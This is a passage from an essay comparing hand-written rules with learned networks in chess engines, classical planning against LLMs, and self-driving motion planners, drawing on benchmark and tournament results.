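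This method, alpha-beta search, always finds a move as good as the full search would find at the same depth. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With b legal moves in every position and a depth of d moves, a full search has to estimate bᵈ final positions. If the program happens to try the best move first every time, alpha-beta needs only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up and down. For 30 legal moves and a depth of six, that is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. Real programs fall somewhere in between. Their authors have written many rules for guessing which moves to try first, and others for searching unpromising moves less deeply. Rules of the second kind can miss a good move, but they let the program look much further ahead elsewhere.

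### A hand-written evaluation function

The estimate comes from an evaluation function, which takes a position and returns a number. Shannon suggested one in 1950. Leaving out the kings, it is

score = 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP − 0.5ΔW + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. The letters stand for queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns (those that other pawns can't easily defend) and legal moves. If White has an extra knight, two fewer pawns, one more weak pawn and six more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so White is ahead by about a pawn.

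A formula like this misses a lot, such as an exposed king or a blocked position in which an extra piece is useless, so programmers spent decades adding terms. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008, had one of the best hand-written evaluations. Experts chose its chess concepts, and the developers tuned the numbers on Fishtest, a network of donated computers that plays thousands of games between old and new versions of the code.

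### From rules to a small network

On 6 August 2020 the developers added a neural network called NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" design that came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The search stayed the same. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the new version gained 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 games on one processor thread, and 89.5 over 40,000 games on eight. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of

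1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so 92.8 points means scoring 63%, counting a draw as half a win. These were very fast games, with 10 or 20 seconds per side plus a fraction of a second per move. Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, as Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, but that figure includes other improvements.

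The network was cheap enough to use throughout the search because one move changes very little on a chessboard. Each input to the first version stood for a combination such as "white king on g1 and white knight on f3", and was either on or off. There were about 41,000 inputs for each side's king, but at most 30 were on at once. The first layer adds up a stored list of 256 numbers for every input that is on. When the knight moves from f3 to e5, the program doesn't have to add them all again:

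new total = old total − list for knight on f3 + list for knight on e5

Updating the totals for both kings takes about 1,000 additions and subtractions, compared with about 15,000 to calculate them from scratch. The program has to recalculate one of the totals from scratch only when a king moves. The first layer holds more than 10 million weights, but the layers after it need only about 17,000 multiplications. These later layers use small whole numbers, and an ordinary processor can multiply many of them at once.

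The network was still slower than the rules. With NNUE, Stockfish examined more than 50 million positions per second, half as many as before, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Better estimates more than made up for the lost speed. At first the developers kept the hand-written function for positions where one side was well ahead in material. According to the log entry in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), this brought a big speedup, and a rough estimate is usually good enough when one side has an extra rook.

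By July 2023 Stockfish's hand-written evaluation rules were contributing almost nothing. The developers deleted them after three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the version without them lost 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 points. In the log entry for the deletion, reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they also suggested that a faster, less accurate network might do the same job. Stockfish 16.1, published in February 2024, was the first release without the rules, and it included a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. Stockfish 19, published in September 2026, dropped the smaller network because it had underperformed in some positions.

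According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in a forum post called *SF wiki exploration (NNUE training outer flow)*, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points behind the network by the time it was removed, which corresponds to a score of 81% for the network. After 2020 the developers were working on networks and tuning the search to suit them, so the rules had little chance to keep up, and the 2020 test is the fairer comparison. Stockfish gained about 80 points a year from all causes between 2016 and 2021, so the switch to the network itself was worth about 14 months of ordinary progress.

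### Leela Chess Zero's larger network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero. It also searches explicitly, but it examines far fewer positions and spends much more computation on each. Its network gives two outputs, a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the result. A form of Monte Carlo tree search then decides which move to examine next by choosing the highest value of

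Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result found after the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a tuned constant. Suppose there are two legal moves and c = 1. After 100 tries, the search has tried the first move 80 times, with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.7, and the second 20 times, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3. The formula gives 0.636 for the first and 0.643 for the second, so the search tries the second move next, although its average result is lower. A person wrote this one-line rule, and the network supplies P and the estimates used to calculate Q.

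Leela's early networks used convolution, in which information spreads from each square to its neighbours, so they often missed the effect of a bishop or rook on the far side of the board. The developers switched to transformers, which can relate any two squares directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the best transformer was nearly 300 rating points stronger than the best convolutional network when each played its most probable move. It also had fewer weights and used less computation. A better design can therefore make a network considerably smaller without replacing any of it with hand-written rules.

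That transformer still has well over 100 million weights. It needs several billion multiplications per position, roughly 100,000 times as many operations as a recent Stockfish network.

### A transformer that plays without search

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and others at Google DeepMind built a chess program that doesn't search ahead at all. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained transformers of up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

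The largest network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. That rating overstates its strength, because people make more mistakes in fast games and a program that doesn't search gains nothing from a longer time limit. The network rated only about 2,300 against other programs. In the team's own tournament, Stockfish 16 rated about 2,700 with a time limit of 0.05 seconds, and AlphaZero rated about 2,500 with 400 tries per move. AlphaZero rated below 2,000 when it only compared the positions one move ahead, so a modest amount of search added around 500 points to its rating.

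The transformer also had help from Stockfish, which the team used to choose among winning moves because the transformer tended to play without making progress when it had several. It received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

Leaving out search did not reduce computation either. The network processes about 80 symbols for each legal move, so with 30 legal moves it performs over 600 billion multiplications. If Stockfish spent its 0.05 seconds on each of those moves separately, at a million positions per second, it would use about 50 billion operations, less than a tenth as many, and play much better.

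| | Stockfish | Leela | DeepMind's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | None |
| Operations for one estimate | Tens of thousands | Several billion | About 20 billion |
| Estimates for one move | Thousands to billions | Thousands to millions | One per legal move |

These are rough calculations from the sizes of the networks, and an operation costs different amounts on different chips.

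Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compares Leela's networks with DeepMind's when neither uses search. Leela's developers tested their own networks on 1,000 chess puzzles and took DeepMind's scores from its paper. At accuracies around 94%, chance can move a score on 1,000 puzzles by 1.5 percentage points, so this method can detect only large differences.

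### Tournaments in 2025 and 2026

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is the main public contest between chess programs. Before NNUE, Stockfish and Leela were close. Leela beat Stockfish in finals in 2019 and early 2020, but Stockfish won in July 2020, when its evaluation was still hand-written, and has won every season since. The recent results below come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

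| Final | Dates | Opponent | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 27 | October 2024 – January 2025 | Leela | 58.5–41.5 |
| Cup 15 | June 2025 | Leela | 12.5–9.5 |
| Season 28 | June – September 2025 | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions | September – October 2025 | Leela | 27–23 |
| Cup 16 | January 2026 | Leela | 13–9 |
| Season 29 | January – April 2026 | Reckless | 59–41 |

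Reckless, like Stockfish, combines alpha-beta search with a small network. Leela didn't reach the Season 29 final. In the semifinal of Chess.com's January 2026 championship, Stockfish had 30 points after 52 games, four other programs of the same type had between 24.5 and 26.5, and Leela had 23. Leela can still win events, and it finished ahead of Stockfish in two 2024 TCEC tournaments in which each program met many opponents.

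The scores depend on the hardware, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, and nobody has found a neutral way to match them. SP-CC's *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* gave Leela twice as much time as Stockfish because the tester's graphics card was slower, relative to his processor, than those in TCEC's machines. Uski, a user in the forum thread *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* (2026), estimated that Leela needs about €20,000 of graphics cards to play as well as Stockfish does on a €500 processor. If that guess is even roughly right, Stockfish's lead at equal cost is larger than the tournament scores suggest.

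### How small the learned part became

Herd's division of planning fits chess well. In both Stockfish and Leela, the search is explicit code and the estimates are learned. When Stockfish's developers kept the search but replaced the hand-written evaluation with a network, the network beat rules that experts had refined for over a decade. The older version was already far stronger than any person, so hand-written rules were adequate for excellent chess, though not the best method available.

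Herd also expected the learned part to stay large, and Stockfish is some evidence against this. Its network does a tiny fraction of the computation that Leela's does on each position, yet the program as a whole plays better. But Stockfish's small network depends on Leela's large one. The first Stockfish networks learned from Stockfish's own searches, and since 2021 the developers have also used Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, they had a strong Leela network rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. This is close to distillation, which Herd thought would work about as well as any method of compression.

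Search makes up for much of what the small network lacks, but it takes a lot of computation. On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, which at tens of thousands of operations each could come to more than 10 trillion operations per second. Search can compensate for a small network because a chess program can simulate a move almost instantly and without error. A planner that had to guess the results of its actions would gain less from looking further ahead, since its guesses would get worse with every step.

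Stockfish's developers have also put some chess knowledge back into the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed redundant threat inputs. A network could in principle learn about threats from the positions of the pieces, but computing them in code leaves a small network with less to do. Brooks's point about human design therefore applies, although training still determines what a threat is worth.

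The search code keeps a table of how far the network's estimates differed from the results of deeper searches in similar positions, and uses it to correct later estimates. The rule for updating the table is hand-written, but its values are learned from the game in progress.

Chess should be an unusually favorable case for __RicG__'s prediction. The rules are exact, anyone can propose a change to Stockfish, and Fishtest would detect an improvement of a few Elo points. An explicit formula that matched the network's estimates and ran faster would make the program stronger. Nobody has produced one, and since 2020 the developers have made the evaluation faster in other ways. Neowin's *Stockfish 16 gets an even higher Elo rating* quotes their explanation that Stockfish 16 compresses the network and takes advantage of the many zeros in its calculations.

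## Planning from a complete formal description

A chess program's evaluation works only for chess, whether people wrote it or a network learned it. Researchers in classical planning want one program that can solve any problem from a written description of its rules. They give it the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. There is no opponent, and every action has exactly the effect described. Herd expected the estimates that guide a search to come from large networks. Classical planners calculate them from the description without any training, and until 2025 they solved far more of these problems than LLMs did. The best LLM has since come to solve slightly more than the best single planner, but it costs much more to run.

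### A delivery problem

Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order along a road. A truck is in B, and a package in C has to get to D. The starting state consists of two facts, "truck in B" and "package in C", and the goal is the fact "package in D". There are three kinds of action.

| Action | Facts it needs | Facts it adds | Facts it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from x to a neighbouring town y | Truck in x | Truck in y | Truck in x |
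| Load at x | Truck in x, package in x | Package in truck | Package in x |
| Unload at x | Truck in x, package in truck | Package in x | Package in truck |

If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a is possible when s contains all the facts it needs. It leads to the new state

s′ = (s − facts a removes) ∪ facts a adds

One plan is to drive to C, load, drive to D and unload. People usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the domain (the kinds of facts and actions), and another gives the objects, starting state and goal of a particular task.

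This task has only 20 possible states, because the truck can be in four places and the package in five. With ten trucks, 20 packages and 50 towns, there are about 4 × 10⁵² states, more than Shannon's estimate of the number of chess positions.

### Calculating a heuristic from the description

A planner needs a heuristic to tell it which states are closer to the goal. A common way to get one is to solve an easier version of the problem, in which actions never remove facts:

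s′ = s ∪ facts a adds

In the easier version, a truck that drives from B to C ends up in both towns. Facts only accumulate, so the program can quickly add every fact that the possible actions produce, repeat this until the goal appears, and trace back which actions the goal depended on. The number of those actions is the heuristic.

The truck in B can drive to A or to C. From A, the easier version needs five actions: drive to B, drive to C, load, drive to D and unload. From C it needs three, so the planner explores C first. The estimate can be too low. If the truck also had to end in B, the real plan would need six actions, but the estimate at the start would still be four, because in the easier version the truck still counts as being in B after it drives away.

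LAMA, a planner from 2010 that researchers often use as a baseline, also looks for landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. Here, one landmark is that the package is in the truck. LAMA runs inside Fast Downward, a widely used planning system. It first searches greedily for any plan, then uses the remaining time to look for shorter ones.

Two newer planners, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, won their tracks at the 2023 International Planning Competition, which has run since 1998 according to *Planner Museum*, by Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues. Scorpion Maidu favours states with combinations of facts it has not seen before, and DecStar splits a task into loosely connected parts. People wrote the search and the method for building the heuristic without tying them to one kind of task, so the same code can plan for trucks, lifts or sandwich-making.

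### LLMs as planners until 2025

An LLM can read the same PDDL files and write out a plan. In 2023 GPT-4 on its own produced working plans for an average of only about 12% of tasks across several domains, although LLMs' faulty plans were useful starting points for a planner. PlanBench, a set of planning tests that appeared soon after GPT-3, became the usual measure. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, called progress on it "surprisingly slow". Many researchers concluded that LLMs were recalling similar plans instead of tracking what each action changed. LLMs solved almost no tasks when researchers replaced the familiar names of objects and actions.

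Classical planners were still well ahead of LLMs in 2025. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine LLMs 93 problems from past competitions. Fast Downward, in its LAMA configuration with a ten-minute limit, solved 97.85%. The best LLMs, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in reasoning mode, each solved 63.4%. Both solved every problem about stacking blocks or running a lift, but no model solved more than one of the 19 problems in which household robots tidy up. In the bartending domain, where a robot has to keep track of which glasses are clean and what it is holding, o1 solved four of 14 problems and no other model solved more than one.

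Several of the LLMs solved all 20 block-stacking problems with shorter plans than Fast Downward's. Their plans averaged between 18.5 and 20 actions, while Fast Downward's averaged 26.9. However, these problems were between 11 and 25 years old, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

### The comparison on 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a harder and cleaner test, and later added newer models to it. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains. PlanBench's block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks, but these had up to 477 and could need more than 1,000 actions. (Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls this test PlanBench, which is a mistake.)

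Each LLM received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common errors. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools, so it could not write and run a program. A program called VAL checked every plan action by action. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers also ran the LLMs on a scrambled version of the tasks, in which random strings replaced all the names, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

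| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
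| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

The change over time is larger than any gap between the leaders. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Hand-written planners have improved much more slowly. LAMA solved 204 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, more than a decade later, solved 234.

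Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small. With one attempt per task, luck matters, and Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with the real ones. Gemini also leads only when compared with one planner at a time. Taking the best of the three planners in each domain gives 253 tasks, so running all three would solve at least that many. Adding Gemini raises this minimum to 282, which suggests that planners and LLMs fail on different tasks.

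### Why the results differ between domains

In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once. Planners base their heuristic on an easier version in which actions never remove facts, so one spanner can tighten every nut. The estimate therefore doesn't get worse when the worker leaves spanners behind, and the mistake may not show up in the search until the worker reaches the end of the corridor. A person who reads the rules can see that the worker should pick up every spanner. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, and LAMA solved 15.

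Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children with and without allergies, can also be solved by repeating a simple routine. Corrêa and colleagues found that LLMs do particularly well in such domains. Planners probably struggle in Childsnack because many sandwiches are interchangeable, so a search can waste time on different orderings of the same plan.

In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. The lift can always go back for someone, so no choice makes a task unsolvable, and the heuristic is a good guide. All three planners solved every task. An LLM can easily find a strategy for a lift too, but it has to write out every action correctly, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions. An LLM that got one action in 1,000 wrong would complete a plan of that length only about 24% of the time. GPT-5, however, produced one valid plan of 1,729 actions. In Rovers, up to 29 vehicles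 collect samples and send back data, and plans can be nearly as long. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than half as many of these tasks as LAMA.

Herd's claim about estimates therefore holds in only some of these domains. A planner needs no learned knowledge when the automatic heuristic is accurate, but when the heuristic is misleading, a system that can recognise the problem's structure has a large advantage.

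### Scrambled names and familiar puzzles

Scrambling reduced GPT-5's total by about a quarter but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%. Gemini may still have recognised some puzzles by their structure, so Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning text it returned. Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

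Scrambling lowered Gemini's total by seven both in the four domains it did not identify (from 141 to 134) and in the other four (from 104 to 97). If success depended on recognising the puzzle, the drop should have been larger in the domains it did not identify. This is good evidence that Gemini can plan from the formal rules. It does not rule out all help from training, because Google's interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a model could use a familiar pattern without naming it. Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning for the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

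### The cost of a plan

Corrêa and colleagues report that the planners ran on one processor core and usually solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, the only LLM in the test whose size is public, solved 157 tasks. It has 671 billion weights and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 740 trillion multiplications. A processor core that does 5 billion operations a second would do 9 trillion in the full half hour, and 50 billion in ten seconds. On this rough estimate, R1 does about 80 times as much computation as a planner that runs for the full half hour, and about 15,000 times as much as one that finishes in ten seconds.

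This is close to strong evidence for __RicG__, since explicit code nearly matched a large network with far less computation. But someone had already decided which facts matter and listed every effect of every action, so the problem is not open-ended. The LLM uses more computation, but it can also do many other things, whereas planners are the result of decades of work on this one problem.

### Shortest plans and other guarantees

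A classical planner returns a plan only if it reaches the goal under the rules as written. With a suitable search and enough time and memory, it will also find a plan if one exists, or prove that the task is impossible by running out of states to explore. LLMs offer none of these guarantees. In Goebel and Zips's tests, o1 sometimes concluded that a solvable problem had no solution. The plan validator VAL can catch an LLM's invalid plans with little computation, but the user is then still without a plan.

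Some planners also guarantee the shortest plan. The best-known method, A*, always explores next the state with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of actions taken so far and h is the heuristic. If h is never higher than the true number of actions still needed, the first plan that A* completes is a shortest one, because every unexplored alternative already has an f at least as high as that plan's length. The minimum number of actions in the easier version of a problem has this property, since any real plan also works when actions never remove facts. Finding that minimum can itself be slow, so planners use quicker estimates that are also never too high.

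The guarantee is useful only if the search finishes. *GenePlan* (2026) reports that in many domains Fast Downward could not find a plan and prove it shortest within 30 minutes. It did very well when allowed to return the best plan it had found by then.

LLMs sometimes find shortest plans for problems on which these searches run out of time. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on block-stacking puzzles with more and taller towers. In a set of 33, it found the shortest plan for 16. LAMA solved seven, six of them with a shortest plan, and an A* planner solved none. The researchers gave the planners only 60 seconds, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

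They also chose puzzles with a simple solution. Each block the goal mentions starts in a different tower, so the best plan is to move everything on top of those blocks to the table and then stack them. Moving a block takes two actions, so

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks in the way) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In the smallest puzzle, the two goal blocks have seven and three blocks on top of them, which gives 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. A program of a few lines could carry out this method and would beat both the LLM and the planners. Gemini seems to have used a similar method in its reasoning, which grew by about 47 tokens for every action in the shortest plan. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini's valid plans were usually 25% to 35% longer than necessary. LAMA found shorter plans than Gemini for two of the smaller puzzles in that set, but much longer ones as the puzzles grew.

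An LLM that has learned such a method could write it once as code instead of working through it for every task. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), LLMs wrote Python heuristics for planners. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) reports that LLMs wrote complete strategies that solved every test task in 14 domains.

### Newer models and missing descriptions

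Nobody appears to have repeated the 360-task comparison with a leading model released after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given how fast the scores rose, newer models may well do better. ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) still described planning as "one of the last bastions that remain standing" against language models.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer but much smaller open models on 1,040 questions. The models had up to 27 billion weights and included recent Qwen and Gemma models. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. They were only slightly better at finding landmarks or working out which facts are reachable, both of which classical planners calculate for their heuristics. Letting the models keep notes in files rarely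 helped. It is unclear whether the largest models have the same weakness.

Training a small network on plans doesn't produce a general planner either. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a network with 1.7 billion weights that was trained on 40,000 examples from ten domains. The network produced valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains, but for none in two unfamiliar domains. A classical planner can start on a new domain as soon as it has the PDDL files.

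Those PDDL files still have to be written, and an LLM can write them from a description in ordinary language and leave the search to a planner, as in *PDDLCoder* (2026). The planner's guarantees then apply only to what the LLM wrote. If the LLM leaves out that a bridge is closed, the planner may return a plan that is valid under the description but sends the truck across the closed bridge.

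## Driving a car through traffic

A self-driving car has to build its own description of the street from cameras and other sensors, and update it several times a second, because nobody can give it a complete one in advance. Engineers usually split the job into perception, which locates lanes, vehicles and pedestrians; prediction, which estimates where the others will go; and planning, which chooses the car's own path and speed. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reported that machine learning had replaced hand-written methods for perception and prediction, but that learned planners could not yet surpass rule-based ones. Learned planners have since caught up in simulation, although the highest-scoring systems use hand-written code to check what a network proposes.

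### The Intelligent Driver Model

A well-known hand-written rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model, which physicists published in 2000 to simulate congested traffic. It sets only the acceleration, and the car steers along the centre of a lane taken from a map:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, a its maximum acceleration and s the distance to the car ahead. The exponent δ determines how early the car eases off as it approaches its target speed. The desired gap s\* is

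s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap when both cars are standing still, T is the time the driver wants to keep behind the car ahead, Δv is how fast the gap is closing and b is a comfortable rate of braking.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, and that a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², δ = 4, s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. If the car ahead is 34 m away and also travels at 10 m/s, the desired gap is 17 m. The formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 m/s², so the car speeds up gently. If the car ahead slows to 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 34.7 m and the acceleration becomes −0.24 m/s². With the same speeds and a distance of only 20 m, the acceleration is −2.2 m/s², which is firm braking.

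The rule has only six numbers to tune. But it reacts only to whatever is directly ahead in the car's lane, so it can't change lanes or make room for another car about to cut in.

### PDM-Closed on the nuPlan benchmark

Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan, a widely used test of planners, from 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Each test puts the planner in a recorded situation and simulates the next 15 seconds in closed loop, so an early mistake changes what the car meets later. The score for one test is

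100 × (product of the pass marks) × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

T, P, S and C each run from 0 to 1. T measures the time left before any collision, P progress along the route, S obedience to the speed limit and C comfort. A pass mark falls to 0, or in some cases to ½, if the car causes a crash, leaves the road, drives against the traffic or hardly moves. A car that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.8 gets 93.75, and one that drives into another vehicle usually gets 0.

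The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does (non-reactive traffic) or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (reactive traffic).

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) extended the Intelligent Driver Model into PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned parts. PDM-Closed assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It runs the model with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centre of the lane and along lines one metre to either side, which gives 15 proposals. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the highest score. If that proposal would lead to a crash within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

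The results below come from 1,118 tests. The "human path" column gives each planner's score for predicting where the human driver went over the next eight seconds.

| Planner | Type | Reactive traffic | Non-reactive traffic | Human path | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 | 64 ms |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 | 7 ms |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 | 43 ms |
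| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written | 77 | 76 | 38 | 27 ms |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 93 | 42 | 91 ms |

Even the plain Intelligent Driver Model beat PlanCNN, the best learned planner in closed loop. PDM-Closed scored another 15 to 17 points higher by comparing several proposals. Its score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 86 without forecasts of other road users, to 88 without the choice of speeds, and to 89 without the choice of lines. It took about twice as long per decision as PlanCNN.

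PDM-Open helps explain why the learned planners did badly. It is a small network that receives only the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent movements, yet it predicted the human driver's path better than networks that also received the surrounding traffic. When it drove the car, its small errors added up until the car left the road, because a network that learns by copying good drivers is trained on few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

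A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan contest against 24 other teams. Its neural network adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, but the simulator used only the first two seconds to control the car. The network therefore raised the contest score for predicting the human driver's path without changing how the car drove.

### Conditions that favoured the rules

PDM-Closed received the exact position and speed of every object around it and a detailed map of the lanes, neither of which is guaranteed on a real road. The reactive traffic followed the same model that PDM-Closed used to generate its proposals, and PDM-Closed chose among those proposals using a rule that closely resembled nuPlan's scoring rule.

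Dauner and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and they tested it in only one simulator. They considered the reactive traffic unrealistically passive and the non-reactive traffic too aggressive, because its cars follow recorded paths and don't react to anything in their way. A replay of the human driver's path scored 94 in non-reactive traffic but only 80 in reactive traffic, probably because the simulated cars didn't behave as the real ones had around the human driver.

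The similarity of the scoring rules probably matters less than it seems. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) ran an older hand-written method on the same tests. The method samples smooth curves around the route and picks the collision-free one with the lowest total penalty, using its own definition of the penalties. It scored 90.4 in reactive traffic and 90.0 in non-reactive traffic, only two or three points below PDM-Closed. However, Look tuned the weights of the penalties on 84 training scenarios, using nuPlan's score as the target.

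### Learned planners since 2023

Networks have improved a great deal on the same 1,118 tests.

| Planner | Type | Reactive traffic | Non-reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from human driving | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | Not reported |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Hybrid | 92.9 | 94.3 |
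| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 95.6 |

Diffusion Planner copies human drivers. It refines random noise step by step into a path for the car while predicting the paths of nearby vehicles.

CaRL learned to drive by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Three of PDM-Closed's four authors worked on it. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argued in *CaRL* that rule-based planners "do not scale to the long tail" of rare cases. Earlier researchers had usually added up many rewards, such as those for progress and position in the lane. Jaeger and colleagues found that training with a popular reward of this kind failed when the network learned from larger batches of experience, while a simpler reward worked better as the batches grew. They trained CaRL on 500 million simulated samples using one machine with eight graphics processors.

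GIGAFLOW trained entirely in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, without any nuPlan data. This self-play makes the task harder automatically, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the network. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW learned only on synthetic maps, among vehicles that all handled the same way. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists GIGAFLOW's score, but the model is not public.

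GIGAFLOW's success has been hard to reproduce. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained networks in a similar way on the map of a real city, but their networks did worse than GIGAFLOW on two other benchmarks. This was partly because the reward had flaws at traffic lights that the networks exploited, and gave them no reason to stop at stop signs. People write the reward, and if they leave out a traffic rule, the network may not learn to follow it. According to *SPACeR* (2025), networks that only maximise a reward may also drive in ways that people do not expect, which makes it harder for them to share the road safely.

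Training in closed loop seems to have reduced the weakness that PDM-Open showed in 2023. Diffusion Planner loses seven points when the traffic reacts, while CaRL loses less than one and Plan-R1, a network that first copied human drivers and then trained with rewards, loses about one. A network trained only on recordings has learned from real drivers, who behave differently from the simulated cars in nuPlan.

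### Networks with hand-written checks

In a typical hybrid planner, a network proposes paths, the planner adds variations, and a hand-written rule chooses among them. This has helped several different networks. The table shows scores in reactive traffic listed by Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Mistakes*, by Look, and by Le Large and colleagues.

| Network | Network alone | With hand-written selection or refinement |
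|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 78.1 | 89.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.8 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive | 85.4 | 93.0 |

The added code helped less when the network was better on its own, but three networks are too few to establish a trend. Some of the gain may come from selection rules that resemble nuPlan's score.

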